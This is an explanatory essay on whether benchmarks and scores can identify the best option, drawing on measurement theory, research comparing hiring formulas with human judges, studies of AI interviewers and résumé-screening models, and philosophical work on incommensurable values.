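# Whether Benchmarks Can Measure What Is Best: Job Candidates, Programming Languages and AI Models

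## What a benchmark measures and what "best" asks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or criteria, with a scoring rule, that people use to compare options. Examples include a bank of exam questions for AI models, a suite of small programs that engineers time in several programming languages, and the scoring sheet an interviewer fills in for each applicant. Each produces numbers that can be ranked, and people naturally take the top-ranked option to be the best. Psychologists and philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about when numbers assigned to human qualities actually measure those qualities.

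A hiring panel choosing among four finalists for one engineering post needs a score that predicts how well each would work in the job, with colleagues they have never met. A team choosing a programming language for a payments service needs a score that separates the language from the skill of whoever wrote the test programs, and that still holds for a payments service. A firm choosing an AI model to draft replies to its customers needs results on someone else's test questions to carry over to its own customers' letters.

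All three also have to decide in what respect they are comparing their options, which the philosopher Ruth Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, calls the "covering consideration". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives the example of two careers, where one may be clearly better for financial stability but neither can be judged clearly better for the sense of purpose it would bring. Some philosophers hold that a comparison with no covering consideration makes no sense. On that view, "Rust is better than Python" is incomplete until someone adds "for speed of execution" or "for getting a first version out by March". Context usually makes the consideration clear, but the reader of a published leaderboard may assume a different one from the one its builder had in mind.

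### From a quality to a number

Skill, usefulness and reasoning ability are constructs, the social science term for qualities that testers want to measure but cannot observe directly. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) describes how to get from a construct to a number. Researchers start with everything people might mean by a word like "usefulness", narrow that to an explicit definition, and name the observable signs that count towards it. They then build instruments, such as instructions for human markers and rules for adding up the marks, and apply them to a sample.

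Their main example is the amount of text in an AI system's output that demeans social groups. Someone has to choose which groups to include and which signs of demeaning text to look for, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease. They also have to decide whether linguists, members of those groups or cheaper crowdworkers will mark the text. Changing any of these decisions can change the measured amount for the same outputs.

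The hiring panel follows the same steps, usually faster. It defines "a good engineer" as someone who writes correct code, explains things clearly and finishes work on time. It drops mentoring because nobody knows how to test it in an afternoon. The panel then picks a two-hour exercise, marks it from 1 to 5, and lets the code count for half. Wallach and colleagues want the definition settled separately from the test, partly so that people who couldn't build the test can still object to what is left out.

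For language models, *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) breaks the later steps into selecting the questions, scoring each answer and aggregating the scores. Aggregation is where choices hide best. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which fits one statistical model to the average scores from many benchmarks, contains a frank admission about its own method: cut one benchmark arbitrarily into two and it in effect gets double the weight, although not a single question has changed. Averages can also mislead when performance is uneven across subject areas, as *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) warns. Suppose one model handles 90% of refund requests well and 50% of complaints, and another handles 70% of each. With equal weights they tie. A firm that receives mostly complaints should not treat them as tied. (Rules for turning several scores into one ranking, known as aggregation rules,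 have a theory of their own.)

### Validity and reliability

Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects what people take it to measure. The textbook chapter *Validity*, from Stanford AIMS Lab, illustrates a failure with a hypothetical coding benchmark whose rankings barely change between runs. In this example, the questions came from a popular tutorial site, and the top models are exactly those that had the site in their training data. The benchmark then measures memory for particular solutions, so a high score doesn't show that a model can code.

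That benchmark has high reliability, which is the degree to which repeated measurements, or different judges, give the same result. If two interviewers give the same answer a 2 and a 5, their scores have low reliability. Adding interviewers helps when the disagreement is random, but it may not when the disagreement is systematic. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) point out in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* that a strict judge and a lenient one give different scores to equally able AI models, and that collecting more comparisons from biased judges only makes the wrong answer more precise.

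The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter adopts a demanding definition of validity from the psychometrician Denny Borsboom: the construct must exist, and differences in it must cause the differences in scores. Scores alone can't establish this, so researchers collect indirect evidence. They check whether the questions cover the construct, which a "reasoning" test made only of arithmetic problems would not do. They also check whether two tests of mathematical reasoning agree with each other more than either agrees with a test of common-sense knowledge. Even good evidence of this kind can leave it unclear whether the tests share one general ability, which is a problem for anyone hoping to name the best model "overall". If four tests all correlate, the data can fit one general ability and two separate abilities that tend to rise together equally well.

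A narrower claim about what a benchmark measures is easier to defend. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) treats a model's error rate on test data as an estimate of its error rate on unseen data drawn in the same way. This is ordinary statistical inference, provided the model wasn't trained on the test data. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) likewise presents its scores as evidence of observed performance and makes no claim about underlying competence. The hiring panel, the software team and the firm all need more than this kind of evidence to judge which option is best.

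### What the numbers can bear

An ordinal scale, such as finishing places in a race, gives only the order of the options. A cardinal scale, such as finishing times, also gives the distances between them. The two main kinds of cardinal scale are interval and ratio scales. On an interval scale, such as Celsius, equal steps are equal amounts but the zero is a convention, so 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. On a ratio scale, such as price or running time, zero means none of the quantity, so it makes sense to call one value twice another.

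One test for telling them apart is to ask which relabellings lose no information. On a ratio scale only a change of unit is safe (*y* = *bx*, with *b* positive). An interval scale also survives a shift of the zero (*y* = *a* + *bx*). On an ordinal scale any new numbers will do if they keep the order. That freedom is what makes averages treacherous, as Larroulet Philippi, in *Against Prohibition*, shows with two sets of minerals ranked for hardness. Here are the same figures as ratings of two candidates by three interviewers, first on the usual 1 to 5 scale and then with each rating *x* replaced by 2 to the power *x*:

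| Candidate | Ratings | Mean | Relabelled ratings | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3, 3, 4 | 3.33 | 8, 8, 16 | 10.67 |
| Ben | 1, 3, 5 | 3.00 | 2, 8, 32 | 14.00 |

Ana wins with the first set of labels and Ben wins with the other. If the interviewers meant only that 5 is better than 4 and 4 is better than 3, their ratings give no reason to prefer either set. Averaging the original labels assumes that every step up the scale is worth the same, and the result depends on that assumption.

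Larroulet Philippi thinks it is sometimes legitimate to compare averages of ordinal ratings, although many methodologists conclude that nobody should. Sometimes one group has the higher average whatever ascending numbers a researcher assigns to the answers. In old American survey data, 4% of the highest income group and 13% of the lowest called themselves "not very happy", while 41% of the highest and 68% of the lowest were "fairly happy" or less. The highest income group has the higher average under any such numbering because a smaller share of it falls at or below each of these levels.

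In other cases, a modest belief about the steps between ratings is enough to compare averages. For example, one set might be rated 1, 2, 3 and 8 and another 2, 2, 3 and 3. Both sets contain a 2 and a 3, which cancel out, so the first has the higher true average if the gap between 3 and 8 is larger than the gap between 1 and 2. A person can be confident of that without believing that all the steps are equal.

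The dispute is nearly eighty years old, and Mayo-Wilson takes a middle position on it in *Measured Inference*. A chief executive asks staff to rate their satisfaction with the company's harassment policies from 1 to 7, and men average 3.2 and women 2.1. The responses differ, but to conclude that satisfaction differs, the executive must also assume something about how responses track attitudes. Mayo-Wilson gives the example of a memory experiment in which one group's rate of correct recall falls by about 0.25 and another's by about 0.08. If recall depends on memory strength along a suitable curve, the second group has lost more memory (0.3 against 0.2). AI benchmark percentages have the same problem. Going from 40% to 60% and from 75% to 95% are equal gains in questions answered, but we can't tell from the percentages alone whether they are equal gains in ability.

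Most real choices also mix scales. Rast (2024), in *Does "Better Than" Have a Common Scale?*, considers someone choosing bathroom tiles by cost, availability and looks. Cost sits on a ratio scale, but for looks there may be only a ranking. Similarly, a team choosing a programming language can measure its hosting bill and running time, but may only be able to rank languages by readability. The team can still assign numbers to readability, but Rast objects that such numbers being convenient for the calculation is no evidence that the distances between them are real.

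### Are human qualities quantities at all?

Ratings of skill may be ordinal only because the tests are crude, as early heat-measuring devices were before the thermometer. According to the more radical quantity objection, skill itself can be greater or less, but there is no fact about how much greater. Larroulet Philippi, in *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?*, traces this objection to critics of Gustav Fechner's nineteenth-century attempt to measure the intensity of sensations. One of them, Johannes von Kries, could not make sense of the idea that one pain might be exactly ten times as strong as another.

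A quantity need not be built up from smaller amounts in an object's parts, as weight is. Temperature is a quantity, yet each part of an evenly warm body is as warm as the whole. The psychologist Joel Michell gives a better reason to doubt that some attributes are quantities. He considers a scale of independence in old age, whose items include climbing stairs, bathing and dressing. Someone who can do everything another person can, and one thing more, is more independent. But losing the ability to climb stairs and losing the ability to bathe are different kinds of loss, so Michell thinks there is no answer to which is larger. He thinks the same of mathematical ability, because hard problems require different mental resources from easy ones.

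Larroulet Philippi has three replies. First, Michell contrasts a set of separate capacities with a uniform "stuff" that people have in various amounts, but a quantity need not be a stuff, as gravitational force shows. Second, if ability is just the set of things a person can do, then two people can't be ranked when each can do something the other can't, so ability is not even ordinal. (Two AI models that each pass 430 of 500 questions, but not the same 430, would be in that position.) The third and main reply is that many psychometricians posit an underlying attribute that causes success on the tasks, rather than defining ability as the list of tasks. They treat the claim that this attribute is quantitative as a hypothesis to test.

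That defence needs support. Charles Richter supplied it for earthquakes in 1935 by defining magnitude precisely enough to test: after correction for distance, instruments in different places should assign the same earthquake the same number. The Lexile research programme on reading ties a question's difficulty to sentence length and the rarity of its words, so researchers can check whether easy and hard questions give the same estimate of a pupil's ability. Larroulet Philippi finds such work rare in the human sciences. The objection therefore does not prove that skill cannot be a quantity, but most people who average skill ratings have not done the work needed to show that it is one.

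### Choices that carry values

Some decisions in building a scale are settled by evidence, and others are harmless conventions, such as using Celsius or Fahrenheit. Ohnesorge (2024), in *We Should Not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values*, calls a choice value-laden when the evidence does not force it and it has morally significant consequences. One example is whether to attribute the carbon emitted in making a product to the country that made it or the country that consumed it. Another is how much weight to give income relative to self-reported health in an index of well-being. The panel's decision to count code for half of the score is also value-laden, and it may determine who gets the job.

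A popular proposal is to let the people affected make these choices. Ohnesorge doubts that this is always compatible with precise measurement, and returns to the example of earthquakes. The older intensity scales ranked a shock by its local effects, from seismograph readings to "general panic", and residents helped supply the reports. Seismologists arrived at a true quantity only by redefining earthquake size as a property of the source, deep underground. That quantity was of little use for mapping local danger, so in this century seismologists revived intensity scales for that purpose. This is one case, and an unusually successful one, but it shows that a measure can improve while becoming less relevant to what people wanted to know.

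### Four different doubts

People who distrust benchmarks often run four complaints together. They are worth separating, because an answer to one may do nothing for the others.

The quality may be hard to measure. One model may in fact draft better replies, but the test ranks another higher. Wallach and colleagues raise this doubt about AI evaluation, as do Katoch and colleagues. Michell's related objection is the most pessimistic, because no improvement in testing would answer it.

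Even a flawless test would not produce a winner if the options have no complete ranking. Philosophers call two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. Joseph Raz argued that such cases exist, and Chang holds that such options can still be comparable through a fourth relation, called parity, besides better, worse and equally good. John Broome, the best-known opponent, attributes the appearance of incommensurability to vagueness in the word "better".

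What is best may also depend on the person or the purpose. Two firms can each have a full ranking of the models, and the rankings can differ without either firm being mistaken. Philosophers of language, including Max Kölbel and Christopher Kennedy, study such "faultless disagreement" over matters of taste and value.

Finally, measuring can change what is being measured, even if the test was sound when it was released. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter cites Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops tracking the original quality once people optimise for it. It gives a hypothetical example in which developers train for a safety benchmark that regulators rely on, while the real risks remain. Measuring can also change the people who read the scores. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term "value capture" for cases where people let a simplified metric replace their own richer values.

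## Formulas against interviewers in choosing a candidate

A hiring panel with four finalists has to pick one, whether or not it trusts its scoring sheet. If it discards the sheet, it will choose by impression and discussion, which also lead to mistakes. People who defend scoring in hiring therefore ask only whether a score misses less about a person than the interviewers who would otherwise decide. They accept that it misses a great deal. Psychologists have compared the two methods since the 1940s.

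### Meehl's comparison

The comparison is between two ways of combining information. Mechanical prediction applies the same rule or formula to every case. In holistic judgement, people combine the information in their heads, or in a meeting, and reach an overall verdict. Both methods can use the same information, and the formula can include an interviewer's rating.

In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies in which trained people and statistical formulas predicted the same outcome, such as the later success of graduate students, from exam scores, grades and ratings of recommendation letters. The formulas predicted better. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reviewed the next 25 years of research and found no study in which judges had predicted more accurately than a formula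 that used the same information.

A later review, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), found a smaller advantage. It pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found mechanical prediction about 10% more accurate on average. Mechanical prediction did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Equal accuracy would still favour the formula, since adding up three numbers takes less time than a meeting.

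In one of Dawes's examples, psychology professors at the University of Oregon in 1969 rated 111 graduate students whom the department had admitted a few years earlier. Dawes compared these ratings with earlier predictions using correlations, which run from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect straight-line relation. The admissions committee's ratings correlated .19 with the professors' ratings, although Dawes could check this for only 23 students. A formula using an entrance exam score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college correlated .38 with the professors' ratings.

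A dean who saw similar figures objected that "twice nothing is nothing". Dawes answered by squaring the correlations, which gives the share of the differences between students that each prediction explains. This was about 16% for the formula and 4% for the committee. Dawes also asked why anyone assumed that the other 84% could be predicted, given how much a career depends on luck, health and colleagues.

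### Why equal weights do so well

A formula needs a weight for each criterion. Dawes calls a linear model "proper" if a statistician has fitted its weights to past cases, so that its predictions match the known outcomes as closely as possible. An "improper" model takes its weights from somewhere else, such as intuition, or counts every criterion equally. When Dawes weighted the three Oregon measures equally, the correlation with the professors' ratings rose to .48, compared with .38 for weights fitted to half of the students and tested on the rest.

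Suppose the hiring panel scores its finalists on a coding exercise, an interview and a test of job knowledge. It first has to standardise the scores by expressing each one as a distance from the average applicant's score, in units of the typical spread. Otherwise a test marked out of 800 would outweigh an interview marked out of 5. The last two columns of the table show each finalist's total with equal weights and with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

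| Finalist | Coding | Interview | Knowledge | Equal weights | Unequal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Dev | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Ewa | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Finn | −0.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 | −0.10 | −0.21 |

Both sets of weights put the candidates in the same order, although the second counts coding two and a half times as much as knowledge. Because both totals combine the same three scores, they correlate at .94 across a large pool of applicants even if the three criteria are unrelated to each other. If people who do well on one criterion tend to do well on the others, with correlations of .30, the figure rises to .97. Changing weights that are already near the best possible ones barely changes the predictions, which statisticians call a flat maximum.

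Adding scores also improves prediction because chance errors in one score partly cancel those in another. If *M* standardised criteria have correlations with the outcome that sum to *S*, and an average correlation *r* with each other, their equally weighted total correlates with the outcome at *S* / √(*M* + *M*(*M* − 1)*r*). For example, if three criteria each correlate .30 with later performance and .30 with each other, their total correlates with performance at 0.9 / √4.8, or about .41, compared with .30 for each criterion alone.

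Fitted weights partly reflect chance patterns in the cases used to fit them. According to Dawes, they need 15 or 20 past cases for each criterion before they do better than equal weights on new cases. In a study of 861 psychiatric patients with eleven test scores each, fitted weights predicted diagnoses better than equal weights did (.46 against .34). In a study of 90 Illinois students with ten measures each, equal weights predicted first-year grades slightly better than fitted weights did (.60 against .57), and student judges did worse than both (.33). Few hiring panels have 60 past engineers in the same job with comparable records.

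Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan even tried random weights, making sure only that each criterion counted in the right direction. On average, these weights did at least as well as the human judges in all five data sets. Dawes and Corrigan advised people to "know what variables to look at and then know how to add".

The choice of weights can still change whom the panel hires. Suppose Gita, who scores 1.8 on coding, −0.6 in the interview and 0 on knowledge, had applied instead of Ewa. With equal weights Gita gets 0.40 and comes third, behind Dev. With the unequal weights she gets 0.72 and comes second. If Carla turns the job down, the weights decide whether Dev or Gita is hired. Weights matter more when candidates who are strong on one criterion tend to be weak on another, which is more common in a shortlist than in the full pool. Candidates who are weak on everything have already been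 cut, so those left who are weak on one criterion tend to be strong on another. Equal weights are therefore safer for cutting 200 applicants to ten than for choosing between the last two.

This defence of scoring also partly answers the worry that skill is not a true quantity. Dawes's argument requires only that higher ratings on each criterion tend to go with better outcomes, whatever the other scores are. The steps between interview ratings don't have to be equal. The sum can then be judged by how well it predicts those outcomes.

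### What people are still needed for

In Dawes's approach, experts decide what to look for and rate what they see, and the formula only adds up the ratings. In a study by the psychologist Hillel Einhorn, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom later died. The doctors recorded features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their severity ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula using the recorded features did predict this.

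The same division of labour helped settle a public dispute in Denver in 1974, when the police wanted a new bullet and civil liberties groups objected. Two researchers asked policymakers what a bullet should and should not do, and asked ballistics experts to rate the available bullets on each point. The policymakers couldn't agree on how to weight these points, so the researchers weighted them equally. The city council accepted the resulting bullet, which stopped an attacker more reliably than the one then in use and was less likely to cause serious injury.

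### Formulas in hiring

Most of these early studies concerned patients and students. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, pooled 25 samples from 17 studies of employees and students. They tried to compare formulas and judges that had the same information, and excluded any comparison in which the formula had information the judges lacked. The judges knew the jobs and organisations, and often had extra information about the applicants.

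The formulas' predictions correlated .44 with job performance, and the experts' overall judgements correlated .28. The gap was similar for success in training (.31 against .16) and smaller for promotion (.42 against .36). Kuncel and colleagues estimate that a firm hiring three in ten applicants would lose a quarter of the benefit of its tests and interviews if it combined the results holistically instead of by formula.

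If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen applicants is the better performer about 65% of the time with a correlation of .44, and about 59% with .28. (Chance would give 50%.) Over hundreds of hires, the difference is worth a lot of money. In a single choice between finalists with similar scores, the one the formula ranks higher is only slightly more likely to be the better engineer.

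The evidence is also weaker than its reputation suggests. The oldest study dates from 1943, and several had fewer than 100 people. After the strictest correction for fitting weights to a small sample, formulas did no better than the judges on two of the outcomes, though no worse. In one study from 1964, academic staff clearly beat the formula, with a correlation of .74 between their predictions and the achievement of 38 students, against .54 for the formula. Formulas predict better on average, but a particular panel may be better than the average panel.

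### Noise between judges

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein offer an explanation of why experts predict less accurately than such simple sums. They distinguish bias, an average error in one direction, from noise, the unwanted scatter that makes judges' scores unreliable. Even if interviewers' errors average out to zero, an applicant's chances still depend on which interviewer they get. The standard measure of error, average squared error, equals bias squared plus noise squared, so noise adds as much error as bias of the same size.

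Noise in interviewers' ratings comes from several sources. Some interviewers are harsher than others. Two equally strict interviewers can respond differently to the same trait, one liking confidence and the other distrusting it. The same interviewer may also rate the same candidate differently on different days. A formula adds no noise of its own, because the same inputs always give the same output. It can still be biased, and it can't remove noise from the ratings people feed into it.

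Research on "models of the judge" supports this account. A researcher collects an expert's past judgements, works out the average weight the expert gives each fact, and uses those weights in place of the expert. In a study of 29 clinical psychologists, 26 predicted diagnoses less accurately than the formula derived from their own judgements. The formula contains no information that the psychologist lacks, but it applies the psychologist's weights consistently.

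Judges have reasons for departing from their usual weights. An interviewer may decide that work history is more informative than usual about one applicant and less informative about the next. If such departures reflected real insight, removing them would make the predictions worse. But Kuncel and colleagues cite research showing that judgement usually adds little or nothing to what a formula predicts from the same facts.

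Dawes knew of one published exception, in which 43 bank loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time and the models of the officers 72%. Another researcher rescaled the financial data, and most of the models then did better than the officers. Dawes added that the ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities, used alone, classified 80% of the firms correctly.

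### Structured interviews

In an unstructured interview, the interviewer follows the conversation wherever it goes and forms an overall impression. In a structured interview, the interviewer asks every applicant the same job-related questions, scores each answer separately against a written scale, and adds up the scores. The interviewer still has to judge things like how well Dev explained a past system failure, but Dawes thinks people do that kind of judging well.

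Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, found structured interviews to be the best single predictor of job performance. Most of their estimates are lower than those the field had relied on since 1998. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, set the old and new estimates side by side. To show how much the results vary, the last column gives the correlation that they estimate about nine in ten workplaces would exceed.

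| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Low end across workplaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | .51 | .42 | .18 |
| Job knowledge test | .48 | .40 | .23 |
| Work sample | .54 | .33 | .21 |
| Cognitive ability test | .51 | .31 | .13 |
| Unstructured interview | .38 | .19 | −.01 |
| Years of experience | .18 | .07 | −.07 |

The revision concerns a statistical problem called range restriction. Firms can record the performance only of people they hired. If they hired only people with high test scores, those scores will be bunched together, and their correlation with performance will look weaker than it would among all applicants. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation upwards. Sackett and colleagues point out that researchers took the size of this adjustment from studies of applicants and then applied it to every study. In about 80% of studies, researchers had tested existing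 employees hired by some other method, whose scores were hardly bunched at all, so the adjustment made the correlation look much stronger than it was.

Other personnel psychologists reject the new figures, particularly the lower estimate for cognitive tests. They say that Sackett and colleagues have in effect removed the adjustment from most of the data, and made too many subjective decisions in doing so. Structured interviews predict better than unstructured ones in both columns, so that finding does not depend on who is right. But the correlation of .42 for structured interviews is an average, and at the low end they predict no better than an ordinary unstructured interview.

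### The broken leg

Meehl himself raised the best-known objection to relying on formulas. If a formula predicts from a professor's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, someone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore it, because the injury is decisive but too rare for anyone to have included in the formula. In hiring, the equivalent might be a phone call revealing that the top-ranked finalist forged a degree certificate.

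Defenders of formulas accept the example but doubt that people can tell a real exception, such as a broken leg, from a hunch. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) tested this with the records of 15 firms that employed people in the same kind of low-skilled service work, similar to data entry or call centres. The firms introduced an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red. They encouraged hiring managers to consider the result but let them overrule it.

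Workers hired with the test stayed about 25% longer than those hired without it, a large gain in a job where the typical worker left after 99 days. Hoffman and colleagues could make this comparison because the firms introduced the test at different times in different places. The researchers then counted how often each manager made an exception, such as hiring a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions open to them. Workers hired by the managers who made the most exceptions left sooner than those hired by other managers at the same location. If managers had made exceptions only when they had information that the test didn't capture, those workers should have been the best hires.

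A manager might reasonably accept a shorter stay for better work. Hoffman and colleagues checked this at the firms that recorded output per hour, and found no sign that exceptions led to higher output. Refused offers are harder to deal with, because the records show only who was hired. A manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined looks like someone overruling the test. The firms also did not assign exceptions at random. And an average can't show that every exception was a mistake, since some managers probably did spot broken legs, among a larger number of false alarms.

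A firm can allow for such cases without giving managers unlimited discretion, and Hoffman and colleagues suggest limiting the number of exceptions. Dawes also argues that exceptions can be unfair. If a committee admits someone with a low score because of a special talent, it rejects someone with a higher score who might have had an equally impressive talent that nobody looked for.

### AI interviewers

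If noise is the main weakness of human interviewers, making interviews more uniform should improve hiring even when people still make the decisions. Jabarian and Henkel (2025) tested this in *Voice AI in Firms* with about 70,000 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human and AI interviewers followed the same guide and could adapt their follow-up questions. In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and a standardised test before deciding whether to make an offer.

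Of the applicants interviewed by the AI, 9.73% received an offer, against 8.70% of those interviewed by a person, though the firm's recruiters had expected the AI interviews to produce worse results. Applicants interviewed by the AI were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to be employed there for at least a month. Transcripts showed that the AI covered more topics on average. The 2026 version of *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) also reports no fall in the productivity of the people hired, and attributes the gains to interviews that were more consistent but still responded to each applicant.

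Recruiters gave higher interview marks to people the AI had interviewed than to people they had interviewed themselves, so some of the extra offers could reflect more lenient marking. If so, the extra hires should have been weaker. But among those who accepted an offer, the AI group was 6% more likely to still be employed a month later. The improvement therefore seems real, but the trial tested the AI only for gathering information, not for choosing candidates. About 5% of the applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and 7% of the interviews had technical problems. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, cautions that results from a trial with one provider, one labour market and one type of job may not apply to others.

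### AI models that read résumés

Many firms now have AI models read applications, and two studies from 2026 tested how well they do. The main difficulty in testing them is knowing which applicant is better. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) constructed pairs in which the answer was certain. For each of 186 real job advertisements, they generated a résumé that met exactly the stated requirements. They then removed some required qualifications to make a worse version, or added some preferred ones to make a better version. The better candidate had everything the other had and something more, which is called dominance, so no sensible weighting of the qualifications could reverse the order.

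Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, chose the better candidate in 96% of pairs. Many other models scored below 95%, and larger and newer ones generally did better. The models could also decline to choose, which was the right answer when two résumés listed the same qualifications, but they did not reliably do so. Among equally qualified applicants, some models favoured Black candidates and women for some occupations, including software engineering. Castleman and colleagues regard a high score on their test as necessary but not sufficient for a good screener. Choosing between Dev and Gita is harder, because each is better than the other at something.

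*Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) varied the presentation of résumés while keeping the qualifications fixed. Chen and Xiao wrote 102 fictional candidate profiles for 17 occupations and produced five résumés from each: a plain one with bullet points, a wordier one, one in paragraphs, one polished in the style of AI writing, and one with the kind of jumbled layout that file conversion can cause. Six small open models scored each résumé separately. The best model, Llama-3.1-8B, ranked the stronger candidate higher in 78% of pairs. When only the presentation changed, its result for the same pair changed 30% of the time. For the other models, the figure ranged from 29% to 46%.

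A new layout sometimes corrected an earlier error, and one pair in five consisted of candidates at the same level, where a different verdict does little harm. Stability alone also isn't enough. Two old-fashioned keyword-matching programs changed their verdicts only 4% to 5% of the time, but put the stronger candidate ahead in fewer than half of the pairs.

These are small models, well behind the best of late 2026, and larger ones probably make fewer such errors. The results still bear on what counts as a formula. A model that reads a whole résumé and returns one overall score is doing something close to holistic judgement, even though it runs on a computer. Much of the advantage that Meehl and Dawes found in formulas came from treating the same evidence in the same way every time, which these models did not do. Under Dawes's division of labour, the model would extract particular facts, such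 as years of experience and required skills, and a fixed sum would give the total. Chen and Xiao included a rule of this kind, which made no errors, but this was guaranteed because they had built the candidates from the same facts that the rule counted.

### The criterion problem

Every result so far depends on what the researchers counted as success. Kuncel and colleagues used supervisors' ratings, promotion and results in training. Hoffman and colleagues used time in the job, and Jabarian and Henkel used whether a person started work and stayed a month. In psychology, the criterion is the outcome a test is meant to predict, and the criterion problem is that the available criteria are poor stand-ins for what employers mean by the best candidate. For example, an engineer who rebuilds the payments system and leaves after two years does worse on time in the job than a mediocre colleague who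 stays for ten.

How far formulas beat judges also depends on the criterion. In the studies that Kuncel and colleagues pooled, formulas led by .16 in predicting job performance but by only .01 in predicting a group of academic outcomes that included degree completion and professors' evaluations. The academic comparison included few students.

Supervisors' ratings are themselves holistic judgements, so when researchers report that a formula predicts performance better than an interviewer does, they often mean that it better predicts another person's opinion. If supervisors underrate quiet people, a formula fitted to their ratings will consistently mark down quiet applicants. Using output per hour avoids this in a call centre, where each person works alone at one task, but it's much harder to find such a measure for an engineer whose main contribution may be to other people's work.

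Employers may also care about things that measures of individual performance leave out, such as the diversity of their staff. Sackett and colleagues report that the gap between the average scores of White and Black test-takers is 0.79 standard deviations for cognitive ability tests and 0.23 for structured interviews. Structured interviews therefore combine good predictions with a smaller gap. Work samples predict slightly better than cognitive tests but have a gap of 0.67. A firm that wants both accurate predictions and a diverse staff has to decide how much of one to give up for the other, which it can't work out from the correlations alone.

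Dawes admitted that the outcomes in these studies were "short-term and unprofound", but replied that critics who think human judgement would better predict something deeper have to explain why. The distant future is harder for everyone to predict, and nobody had shown that formulas lose accuracy faster than people do. This is a fair defence of formulas against interviewers, but it gives much less support to the claim that the applicant with the highest score is the best one.

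For graduate admissions, Dawes would have liked to predict "professional self-actualization", which nobody could define well or observe until at least 20 years after graduation. Nobody can fit weights to an unrecorded outcome, so Dawes suggested adding up the things that probably contribute to it, such as intelligence and past accomplishment. The hiring panel could likewise add up the qualities it thinks make a good engineer. It would then judge all four finalists by the same standard, but it would have no later data to show whether that standard was right.

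## The view that some options cannot be ranked

Suppose the hiring panel is choosing between Dev and Gita. Gita is a much better coder, but Dev did better in the interview and on job knowledge. Dev has the higher total with equal weights, but Gita does with the weights that favour coding. With better evidence, the panel might learn which weights to use. But some philosophers think that a panel with all the evidence could still find that neither candidate is better and that they are not equally good. No pair of totals could then describe them correctly, because two numbers are either equal or one is higher.

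### The small improvement argument

In an influential example from Joseph Raz, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. If the two were equally good, a slight improvement to the legal career would make it better than the musical one. Raz thinks it would not, which implies that the two careers are not equally good.

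*The Possibility of Parity* (Chang 2002) calls this the small improvement argument. We can apply it to the two candidates by imagining Gita-plus, who is exactly like Gita but solved one more short problem in the coding exercise.

1. Gita is neither better nor worse than Dev for the post.
2. Gita-plus is better than Gita.
3. Gita-plus is not better than Dev.
4. Therefore Gita is not better than Dev, not worse than Dev, and not equally good.

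Suppose that Gita and Dev are equally good, meaning that each is at least as good as the other. Gita-plus is better than Gita, so Gita-plus is at least as good as Dev. The panel denies that Gita-plus is better than Dev, so Dev must also be at least as good as Gita-plus. But Gita is at least as good as Dev, and therefore at least as good as Gita-plus, which contradicts the claim that Gita-plus is better than Gita. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) give a proof of this kind in *The case for comparability*, although they reject the argument's conclusion.

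A small improvement breaks a real tie. If two applicants have identical records and one of them then solves an extra problem, that applicant is better. Dev and Gita are not tied in this sense, because the extra problem leaves the panel as undecided as before. Similarly, a team torn between a fast programming language and a readable one may stay torn when the fast one becomes 1% faster.

### A ranking that nobody knows

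Perhaps one candidate is better and the panel can't tell which. People who are merely unsure would react to Gita-plus in the same way. If Dev's value to the firm is 70 on some scale, and Gita's is somewhere between 60 and 80, then raising Gita's by 1 hardly helps the panel decide. The panel can say that it doesn't know whether Gita-plus is better than Dev, but it isn't justified in saying that she is not better.

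Chang takes this objection seriously but denies that it covers every case. Someone may find that a cup of coffee tastes neither better nor worse than a cup of tea, and that a slightly more fragrant tea still wouldn't taste better than the coffee. That person seems to have nothing left to discover about which drink tastes better to them. The philosopher Jeff McMahan objected that the memory of the coffee fades before one tastes the tea, so Chang offers a second example, of two dresses that a shopper can see side by side.

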